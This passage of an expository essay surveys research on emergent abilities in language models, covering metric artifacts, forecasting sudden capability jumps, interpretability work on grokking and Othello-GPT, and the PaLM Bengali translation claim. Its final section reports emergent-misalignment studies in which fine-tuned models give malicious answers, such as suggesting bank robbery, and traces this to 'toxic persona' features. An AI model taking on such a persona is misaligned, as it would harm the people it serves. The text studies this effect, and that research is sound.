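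Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper is more cautious, claiming only that some reported emergent abilities seem to be products of the analysis. It explicitly does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric created every jump in language models.

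### When only a correct answer will do

One reply is that strict scoring is often the right choice. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo argues for partial credit with the example of adding 100 and 278, where 376 is a much better answer than −9.34. Jason Wei responds that only the right answer really matters in arithmetic. The same holds for a computer-checked proof, which is worthless if one step is false.

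A jump in usefulness can be real even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. This matters for agents, whose tasks can take hundreds of steps. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability 0.99 and cannot recover from a mistake, it has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 0.999, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible tasks about ten times as long. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so this calculation is only an illustration.

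Anyone who knew how p grows and how many steps a task takes could predict the jump by calculating when agents would start to complete the task. But forecasters would have to measure the right quantity in advance. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta that the abilities are still unpredictable in one sense, because the work on metrics doesn't explain how to tell when, or on which metrics, an abrupt improvement will appear.

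### Jumps that survive a smoother score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps that persisted under continuous metrics. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved throughout training. They plotted performance on 12 sets of questions against pre-training loss instead of model size. On eight sets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size.

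Those four sets were MMLU, a comparable Chinese examination called C-Eval, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese. For the two examinations, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the right option, and the threshold stayed the same. The Brier score began to improve a little earlier, but only up to the value a model would get by giving all four options equal probability. A model at that level is no longer confident in wrong answers, but it has not yet learned to pick the right ones. They did not repeat this check on the mathematics problems, so the evidence there is weaker.

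Du and colleagues found that performance stays flat at first and then climbs gradually, so an ability can start to appear abruptly without arriving all at once. They nevertheless redefine an emergent ability as one that models with a lower loss have and models with a higher loss lack. This definition explains why a small model trained on plenty of data can do things that a larger, less thoroughly trained one can't, which is hard to explain with a definition based on size.

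It also lets a developer who has seen one model pass a threshold use the loss curve to predict when another model trained on the same data will pass it. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern on a small artificial task, in which models of different sizes mostly gained the ability to resume an interrupted sequence at about the same loss. But nobody knew the threshold of 2.2 before a model had reached it. That figure also depends on the text and tokenizer that Du's group used, and the group says there is no guarantee that larger models will meet further thresholds.

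### The same model, trained again

Most graphs of ability against scale show one model of each size, because training a large model repeatedly would cost too much. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined what difference repetition makes. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training 200 times for each size with different random seeds, which are numbers that determine the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

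The smallest networks all failed. Above a certain size, some runs generalised well to longer numbers and others did badly, with few in between. As the networks grew further, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. Someone who trained only one network of each size could therefore see a leap, a steady improvement or even a decline, depending on the random seeds.

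A sudden jump in one series of models can thus come from a smooth change in the odds that a training run succeeds. The jump still reflects a real difference between the models, and the clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The smallest size at which any run succeeded was also well below the size at which most did. The scale at which an ability appears may therefore partly reflect how reliably models learn it, not only whether they are large enough to learn it at all.

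Zhao and colleagues then looked for the effect in a real language model, the half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They reset part of its upper layers at random 80 times and trained each copy further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up a tenth of the material, one cluster of copies scored near zero and another scored 25 percent or more. A version three times as large reached the higher level every time. Random guessing gives 25 percent, so the clusters differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to give its answer in the required form. The experiment shows that this habit appears in an all-or-nothing way, but it doesn't show that knowledge of law or physics does.

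In a third experiment, the networks learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules equally well. Most of the larger networks learned the correct grammatical rule and got every new sentence right, while a few learned a cruder rule based on word order and got every one wrong. Training loss varied only slightly between runs, and its distribution had a single peak, so a forecaster who looked only at the loss could not have known that the networks would get opposite results on new sentences.

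In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked how abilities appear during training. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies at regular intervals, and studied five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed. In one task, the model had to recognise a repeating sequence and supply its next element. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy and the next, at a point that differed from seed to seed. Larger models reached that point earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes.

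This is a jump in p itself, so the formula p^n cannot account for it. However, the researchers tested one prompt at a time because the model learned different examples of the same task at slightly different moments, and an average over many examples would look smoother. The same reasoning may explain why the overall loss falls so regularly. If a model learns thousands of small things abruptly, each at a different time, its total loss will decline almost smoothly. Ganguli's group compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season.

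### Predicting a jump before it happens

A real jump may or may not be predictable in advance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict jumps using only models that still performed at or near the level of guessing. Like Du's group, they saw thresholds on MMLU even under a continuous, probability-based score, and they also saw one on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. They fine-tuned models by training them further on examples of the task. This lets weaker models pass the threshold, and the more examples they get, the weaker they can be.

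The researchers fine-tuned copies of a weak model on different amounts of data and recorded the pre-training loss at which performance began to rise. They then fitted a curve:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{a} + C$$

E is the loss at the threshold, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and C are constants fitted to the results. Reducing D to the few examples that fit in a prompt gives a prediction for models with no fine-tuning.

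Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, an openly available family of models, by fitting the curve to the 3-billion-parameter version and checking it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. That is useful but fairly loose, since Hoffmann's formula gives Chinchilla and Gopher losses only about 0.05 apart. They also measured how early they could have made the prediction. On MMLU, they could have used models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the threshold. The figure was 3.9 for school mathematics problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

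None of these would have covered the 13-fold gap between the two largest GPT-3 models. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which extrapolated from models with a thousandth of the compute but covered only tasks on which models had already begun to improve. Snell and colleagues also predicted a threshold for APPS, a hard programming test on which Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved almost nothing. They put it at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but couldn't check it because Meta had not trained a LLaMA 2 of that size.

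The method requires someone to name the ability in advance and collect examples of it, which is feasible for a known danger such as writing malicious software but not for an ability that nobody has thought to test. Snell and colleagues suspect that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

Another approach is to measure low success rates more precisely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a technique called PassUntil, which estimates the probability of solving an individual problem at such high resolution that it can be predicted from small models. A success rate of one in 100,000 looks like zero on an ordinary test, but researchers can extrapolate from it. The paper also says that many people took the word "emergent" as evidence that forecasting was impossible.

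Smooth improvement does not guarantee a good forecast either. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five model families on 12 benchmarks, question by question, to trace how multiple-choice scoring weakens the correlation between performance and compute. In one set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training compute for about 90 percent of questions. That share fell to about 40 percent when they considered only the listed options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

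Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it divides the remaining 0.6 equally among the other three, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change as models grow, and these changes do not cancel out over many questions. The Brier score had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps a year earlier, but it did not restore the connection with compute, so a metric that makes progress look gradual may still not make it easy to predict.

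Poor experiments on small models add to the difficulty. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that small models are very sensitive to settings such as the size of the parameter updates. The researchers saw no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings for each model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. They were predicting loss, which is easier to predict than ability, but a badly tuned small model will be a poor guide to either. They also conclude that better metrics remove some, but not all, of the irregularity in task performance.

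A measurable change inside a model can precede the sudden appearance of an ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language until they learned to continue a repeated sequence by copying. Each learned to do so abruptly, and at a different time. Howe also tracked when each network formed a component that takes information from the previous token. This component appeared about 975 training steps before the ability, or roughly 15 percent of the run, and the order in which the networks formed it almost exactly matched the order in which they learned to copy. The training loss predicted nearly the same order, but only about 50 steps ahead, when the jump was practically under way.

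Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and applied it to new networks. It predicted the time of the jump within a 300-step window for all ten networks of a wider design and for nine out of ten trained on a different artificial language. But it gave false alarms for all ten networks that could not learn to copy and were trained on a language where looking back at the previous token was useful in itself. Combining the internal sign with an early change in behaviour removed these false alarms. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities whose precursors researchers already understand. For most abilities of large models, nobody knows what the precursor would be.

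Models' abilities can also surprise forecasters when developers change how they train them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested a way of predicting models' abilities half a year ahead by comparing transcripts of older tests that the best models now pass easily. The predictions underestimated how good the reasoning models of early 2025 would be at mathematics. The forecasts had been calibrated on data from models that lacked the new kind of training used for those reasoning models.

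## Whether training builds new structure inside the network

Researchers cannot tell from test results alone whether a network has formed a new mechanism or only stored more of its training examples, so they also examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when producing an answer.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small separate program that predicts a property of the input from the activations at one layer. To train it, they run the network on many inputs for which the property is known and record the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, only takes weighted sums of the activations. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property.

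A probe may detect information that the network does not use. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against inferring a mechanism from a probe alone. A powerful probe may compute the property itself from information that the network merely passed along. They recommend using simple probes and repeating the measurement on a network with random weights.

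To find out whether the network relies on the information, researchers intervene on it. One method deletes whatever the probe was reading:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Here h is the list of activations and w is the list of weights that the probe applies to them. The new activations have no component in the direction of w, so the probe can no longer extract the information. If the network then does worse at its task, it was probably using that information. If its performance doesn't change, the result is less conclusive, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. Another method replaces the component along w with the one from a different input and checks whether the output changes to match.

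*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a classic case from 2017. Researchers had trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and a single neuron turned out to track whether a review was favourable. The network wrote positive text when they fixed that neuron's value at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero. The neuron affects the tone but generally doesn't determine the next character, so it explains only part of what the network does.

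### Grokking

Researchers have come closest to a full explanation with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of such operations. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of those right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed almost no sign of generalising until step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to reach the same accuracy. They called this late generalisation grokking.

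The delay grew quickly as the researchers removed training data. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training, more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other techniques. On one of the more complicated formulas, the networks never generalised within the allotted time, even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network adds by rotating around a circle:

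1. It converts each input number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. It combines the two input numbers using the identities taught in school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals one if c is correct and is smaller otherwise.
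4. It does this for five values of k and adds up the results, and the answer with the highest total wins.

For 100 + 20 with k equal to one, the first number is 100/113 of a full turn and the second is another 20/113. Together they make one full turn and 7/113 of the next. A full turn returns to the starting point, so the answer is 7. A single value of k separates right from wrong only narrowly, because the right answer scores 1 and some wrong answer always scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. Adding the scores across values of k makes the right answer stand out, because each k gives high scores to different wrong answers.

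Nanda's group tested this account by altering the network. When they removed the five frequencies (the five values of w), the network performed no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies from its output lowered the loss by 70 percent, so those had contributed only noise. The group also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas without changing the network's accuracy.

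Nanda's group deduced how a tiny network generalises from a detailed account of its neurons, though this took a great deal of manual work. Their result is a counterexample to Havlík's view that nobody can make such a deduction. It is also the sort of evidence for emergence that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, because a few coarse-grained variables predict the network's answers.

### What grew before the jump

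Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could follow the mechanism through training. They measured how well the network did on all pairs if it could use only those frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without them. Training fell into three phases. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

| Epochs | Inside the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
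| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs and makes no use of the five frequencies | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation mechanism grows, and answers to the training pairs come to depend on it | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised solution fades | Jumps to nearly 100 percent |

The rotation mechanism grew for about 8,000 epochs while test accuracy stayed low, because the memorised solution, which is useless for new pairs, was still interfering. Weight decay then removed the memorised solution, since the rotation mechanism does the same job with smaller weights.

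The loss on new pairs, a continuous measure, also fell abruptly, so the jump was not an artifact of strict scoring. Training built the new mechanism gradually, but the switch to it from the old one was sudden. A forecaster who saw only the answers would have had no warning. One who measured the five frequencies would in principle have had plenty, but Nanda's group identified those frequencies from the finished network. The group says it has no general way to predict when such a switch will occur.

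The cause of the delay is less settled than the mechanism. Nanda's networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar, but Power's group turned weight decay off in its slowest runs, and those networks still generalised eventually. With enough training data, the delay disappears, although the loss still falls sharply at some point.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like ones. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, so it is hardly a sign of approaching general intelligence. According to Barez and colleagues, no one has shown that the measurements from these small networks apply to the pre-training of large language models, which differs in the amount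 of data, the weight decay and how often the model sees each example.

### A board inside an Othello network

Othello-GPT, the network trained on Othello moves, had a more complex system to learn than modular addition, which is a single operation with a known formula. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves does not give the colours directly, so a person would have to replay the game to work them out.

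Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. They then trained a second copy, leaving out all games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible. Its top choice was illegal only 0.02 percent of the time, so memorised games cannot explain its accuracy.

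Two-layer probes recovered the state of each square with a 1.7 percent error rate at the best layer, compared with about 26 percent on the same network with random weights. Linear probes did little better on the trained network than on the random one, and the researchers concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Li's group chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different state for it, then let the network finish computing. If the network was using the board, it should now have predicted the moves that were legal on the altered board. The researchers counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed on that board. The adjustment reduced these errors from an average of 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even on positions that no legal game can reach, where the network could not have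 memorised what to do. In those positions, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

The linear probes failed because they tested for black and white discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the same network represents the board linearly, but as "mine" and "yours". The colour of a disc depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine two yes-or-no facts in that way. A failed probe can therefore mean that researchers looked for the wrong variable. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models of different designs, all trained on the game, picked up the layout of the board.

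Later work on individual neurons suggests that the network works out the board and the legal moves with a large "bag of heuristics", although the researchers could not rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just taken square A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It makes mistakes, which later layers correct, and its rule doesn't extend to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. Many other neurons detect particular patterns that make one particular move legal. The network may rely on such heuristics partly because a transformer cannot feed the finished board from one move into its early layers for the next, so it can't update the board after each move as a person does.

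Krakauer and colleagues cite this reading as a reason to doubt that the board is a compressed model, which is fair. They also call the evidence for the board's causal role weak, which seems too harsh given the interventions, particularly those on impossible positions. The heuristics explain how the network computes the board, and the network could still use the board afterwards.

Researchers have found heuristics in networks that play games, but also evidence of look-ahead. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that learned to choose strong moves, while Othello-GPT learned only to choose legal ones. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela's network represents the best moves for later turns and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on those representations.

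### Syntax in a language model

Researchers have also seen structure form in a model of ordinary English, which is less artificial than games and arithmetic. BERT is a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between words, learn to focus on grammatically linked words. For example, if the hidden word is "nests" in a sentence about building ugly nests, one head might draw on the adjective and another on the verb.

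Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tracked these heads during training. In every run, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The grammatical heads appeared abruptly as the drop began. Somewhat later, before the drop ended, the model began to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The jumps remained when the researchers used continuous measures.

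They then intervened in the training itself by adding a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum \gamma$$

Here γ measures how much attention passes between two grammatically connected words, and the sum covers all such pairs. A positive λ penalises this attention, and a negative λ rewards it. When the penalty applied throughout training, the heads did not form and the grammatical ability did not appear. This suggests that the ability depends on the structure, though the penalty also obstructs any other mechanism that needs to compare the same words. Rewarding the structure throughout training improved results early on but produced a worse model later.

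The complexity of BERT's internal representations fell for most of training but rose sharply after the heads appeared and before the ability did. This complicates at least the simple version of Sutskever's compression hypothesis, in which a model improves by steadily compressing what it has learned.

The internal structure appeared abruptly in BERT but grew slowly in modular addition, so a sudden jump in ability does not always mean that structure was building gradually beforehand. Barez and colleagues report further examples of both kinds. In a 2025 study, language models went through a plateau before their factual knowledge improved, and the components they use to recall facts formed during that plateau. Researchers used a 2026 method, which groups training examples whose losses fall together, to find concepts that a model learned abruptly with no bump in its overall loss.

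It is still hard to show that a structure is new. One common technique compares a model before and after further training and lists the features that only the later version seems to have. Barez and colleagues warn that this technique produces false positives, partly because an existing feature may only have changed direction in activation space. They also note that nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede new abilities is retrospective, because researchers studied the finished mechanism first and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. Howe's forecasts for small copying networks are an exception because they used a rule fixed in advance.

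### Patterns in untrained networks

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to recover the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of language models, including Meta's Llama 2. Their first version, which presented the result as a literal map of the world, went viral. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues responded in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) by finding meaningful patterns in models that nobody considers intelligent.

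In one experiment, a small neural network that had never been trained received an input containing noisy versions of the coordinates of places, the countries they were in and many random numbers. A linear probe on its activations still put the places in roughly the right parts of the map. Another experiment applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that summarises many correlated quantities with a few weighted sums, to the interest rates of US government bonds. The first two sums closely tracked the average level of the rates and the gap between long-term and short-term rates, which investors watch as a sign of where the economy is heading.

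They argue that an observation supports a hypothesis only when it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Patterns like these turn up in almost any model whose input is correlated with what researchers are looking for, so finding them in a language model is not evidence that the model is close to AGI.

This is a convincing objection to relying on probes alone. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reach a similar view. They count a world model as learned only if an equally simple probe could not have read it directly from the network's input. The untrained network almost certainly fails this test, since its makers supplied the coordinates. Llama 2's map may fail too, because statistics on which words occur together already contain some geographic information. Othello-GPT does much better, as the comparison with random weights shows.

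The objection is much weaker against experiments that alter a network's internals. Altmeyer's untrained network has no skill that could depend on the map inside it, and the bond analysis only summarises its data. By contrast, altering Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes which moves it predicts, and deleting five frequencies from the addition network leaves it unable to add. Altmeyer and colleagues do not dispute this sort of work, and say they are criticising inflated conclusions rather than the methods.

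Interventions can also mislead. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that even a network with random weights can seem to implement a proposed mechanism if researchers allow a complicated enough translation between the network's activations and the mechanism. This is less of a worry when the translation is simple, as it is for the sines and cosines in the addition network and for "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT.

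The objection's conclusion about AGI still holds, because a learned mechanism is poor evidence of general ability. The addition network contains one of the best-understood mechanisms in any neural network but can only add modulo 113, and Othello-GPT uses a model of the board but can only predict Othello moves. An untidy mechanism is equally poor evidence that a system has reached its limits. Othello-GPT relies on a patchwork of rules, yet its first choice is illegal only once in 10,000 moves.

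The Othello experiments support one step in the compression hypothesis, that learning to predict a sequence can produce a model of the process behind it. The evidence comes from a board game with 64 squares and fixed rules, and the training data contained only legal games. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that in general-purpose systems, researchers will find at most local models, each of which accounts for the network's behaviour only on a particular kind of input.

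## Whether models can do what nobody trained them to do

Othello-GPT's makers did not train it to represent a board, but they did train it to predict legal moves, and that is all it does. The argument that emergence could bring about AGI relies instead on abilities that nobody trained for. That phrase has at least three meanings.

1. Absent from the training data: nothing in the data could have been the basis for the behaviour.
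2. Absent from the training objective: neither the loss nor any reward refers to the ability.
3. Unexpected: the developers did not foresee it.

Rogers and Luccioni (2024) separate the first meaning from the third in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*. Wei uses the second meaning in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, where he describes emergent abilities as "not explicitly specified by the trainer".

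Almost everything a pre-trained model can do is untrained in the second sense, because the loss only measures how well the model predicts tokens. In *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, Nolfi (2023) explains how other skills can develop indirectly. For example, keeping track of what a character in a story has and hasn't seen helps a model predict what that character will say next. Nolfi compares this to evolution, which produced walking and flying as side effects of selection for replication.

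The third sense of emergence depends on what surprises people rather than on the model itself. For example, ChatGPT could produce plausible (though often illegal) chess moves, which might surprise someone who had forgotten how many chess games are on the web. Rogers and Luccioni remark that if this counts as emergence, training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what the web contains.

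### The Bengali claim

In 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* showed PaLM, the Google language model behind the chatbot Bard, answering questions in Bengali. According to BuzzFeed News, the presenter said PaLM had adapted on its own to a language it was not trained to know. James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that with very little prompting it could translate "all of Bengali". Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's own paper put Bengali at 0.026 percent of PaLM's training data. The data totalled 780 billion tokens, so PaLM was trained on about 200 million tokens of Bengali.

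Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesperson said the company had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages but not to translate between them, and that PaLM had learned to translate on its own. The year before, chief executive Sundar Pichai had gone further and said, wrongly, that PaLM had never seen parallel sentences in Bengali and English. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) found 43,046 parallel texts in those two languages in PaLM's training data, and more than 30 million translation pairs across 44 languages.

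The training data therefore included translation from Bengali. Whether the training objective also included it depends on how one describes the objective. The loss had no explicit term for translation, but if a web page gives a Bengali paragraph followed by its English translation, a model can predict the English better by translating, so training rewards translation. The ability may still have been unexpected, since even Google's chief executive was mistaken about what the data contained.

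Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without translations to test whether PaLM had learned from the translations in its data. They measured quality by BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation. Translations made up only 0.5 percent of the training data for a model with 1 billion parameters. Replacing them with other bilingual text cut its average score from 12.5 to 5.1 when it translated French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without examples in the prompt. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Another model of that size scored 17.3 after training on text that the researchers' filters had classified as English, though the filters probably missed some text in other languages.

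Larger models can thus learn to translate from weaker evidence. This is a real form of generalisation, but it still relies on sparse evidence. The experiment also can't settle the Bengali case, because the 8-billion-parameter model averaged only 2.6 on the group of less common languages that includes Bengali, even with all the data, so it had little ability to lose.

Developers can also be surprised because they have been wording their prompts poorly. When asked to translate English sentences into Bengali, the full PaLM model produced the wrong language about a third of the time if the prompt gave the languages' names in English. It produced Bengali 99.5 percent of the time if the prompt gave each language's name in that language.

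### Proving that something was not in the data

Google's researchers could search PaLM's training data, but outsiders usually can't search the data behind commercial models. Rogers and Luccioni argue that nobody has shown any ability to be untrained in the first sense. They write that even when the data are public, researchers lack a method for working out how much and what kind of evidence lies behind a particular answer. In a talk abstract, *A sanity check on emergent properties*, Rogers makes the same point about any claim that a model has generalised beyond its training data.

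The practical problem is contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions, or something close to them, during training. Rogers and Luccioni cite a public index with 375 entries on contamination of particular benchmarks and models. They also cite a finding that OpenAI's models did better on older benchmarks than on newly released ones, which suggests contamination inflated the older scores.

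Writing new questions does not fully solve this, because a question can be new in wording but familiar in substance, and a search for exact matches will miss the overlap. In three popular question-answering benchmarks, about 30 percent of the test questions had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets, which are tiny compared with a language model's. Researchers may also have supplied the answers themselves. Until spring 2023, OpenAI could by default train on what customers sent to its commercial interface, and thousands of researchers had used it to try their hardest test cases.

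This argument shows only that claims of absence are unproven. Without a way to trace answers to data, critics generally cannot show that an ability did come from the data either. There has been some progress since. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a method that measures how closely a model's output probabilities follow the frequency of relevant pairs of phrases in its training data. Researchers applied it to the Pythia models, whose training data are public. On trivia questions, the correlation grew with model size and exceeded 0.35 for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters. On translation and school mathematics, it declined as models grew.

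So larger models seem to rely more on memory when the answer is in the training data, and less when they have to work it out. However, the method counts phrases, so it would miss subtler resemblances between a question and the training text.

### Learning from the prompt

Lu and colleagues (2024) instead attributed apparent emergence mainly to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's group tested four model families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge of Hinduism, which relied on memory, and a grammar test that used nonsense words. Instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) improved general performance, but Lu's group did not regard the improvement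 as genuine reasoning.

This explanation reduces many apparent abilities to in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, but it leaves in-context learning itself unexplained. Nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 to do this, and some researchers had cited it as a leading case of emergence. But Rogers and Luccioni cite experiments suggesting that it develops only when the training sequences are structured like the prompts. If so, the training data encouraged in-context learning even though it wasn't part of the stated objective, much as with PaLM's translation.

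The researchers drew a much stronger conclusion in public. A press release from the University of Bath (2024) stated that language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" and posed no existential threat. The experiments did not support such a forecast, because they showed only what certain models could do without examples, and later models might do more, particularly if developers trained them differently. Models have since settled major open problems in mathematics, so the prediction about reasoning was wrong. The experiments may still describe the models of their time fairly.

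### Emergent misalignment

In some experiments, researchers have controlled the final stage of training and then looked for effects on tasks outside that training. The best known are on emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in 2025. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes their data as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with insecure code. After fine-tuning on these, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

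Betley's group also ran a control in which the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the broad misalignment then disappeared. So the flawed code alone does not explain the result, and the apparent purpose of writing it seems to matter.

Wang's group at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested each model on 44 questions and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. One model was trained only to give bad advice about cars. Asked for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Models trained to give correct advice did not become misaligned.

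The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a numerical reward for its answers. A single number carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training activated something already in the model. Further training on only about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code.

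The fine-tuning objective did not include the malicious answers, and they were unexpected, since Betley's group discovered the effect by accident. Such answers probably did appear elsewhere in the training data. Wang's group analysed GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The group identified ten features, out of 2.1 million, that strongly controlled misalignment, including one for a "toxic persona". Strengthening that feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

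In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such features. In four openly available models, they found individual features that could raise the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 percent. They then searched a million web documents for text related to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also places the cause of emergent misalignment before fine-tuning. Blocking a small set of persona-related directions in the model's activations during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding those directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 percent.

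Not everyone accepts that the model adopts a persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation to similar prompts. They measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data, using the activations of the model before fine-tuning:

$$d = 1 - \frac{h \cdot \mu}{\|h\|\,\|\mu\|}$$

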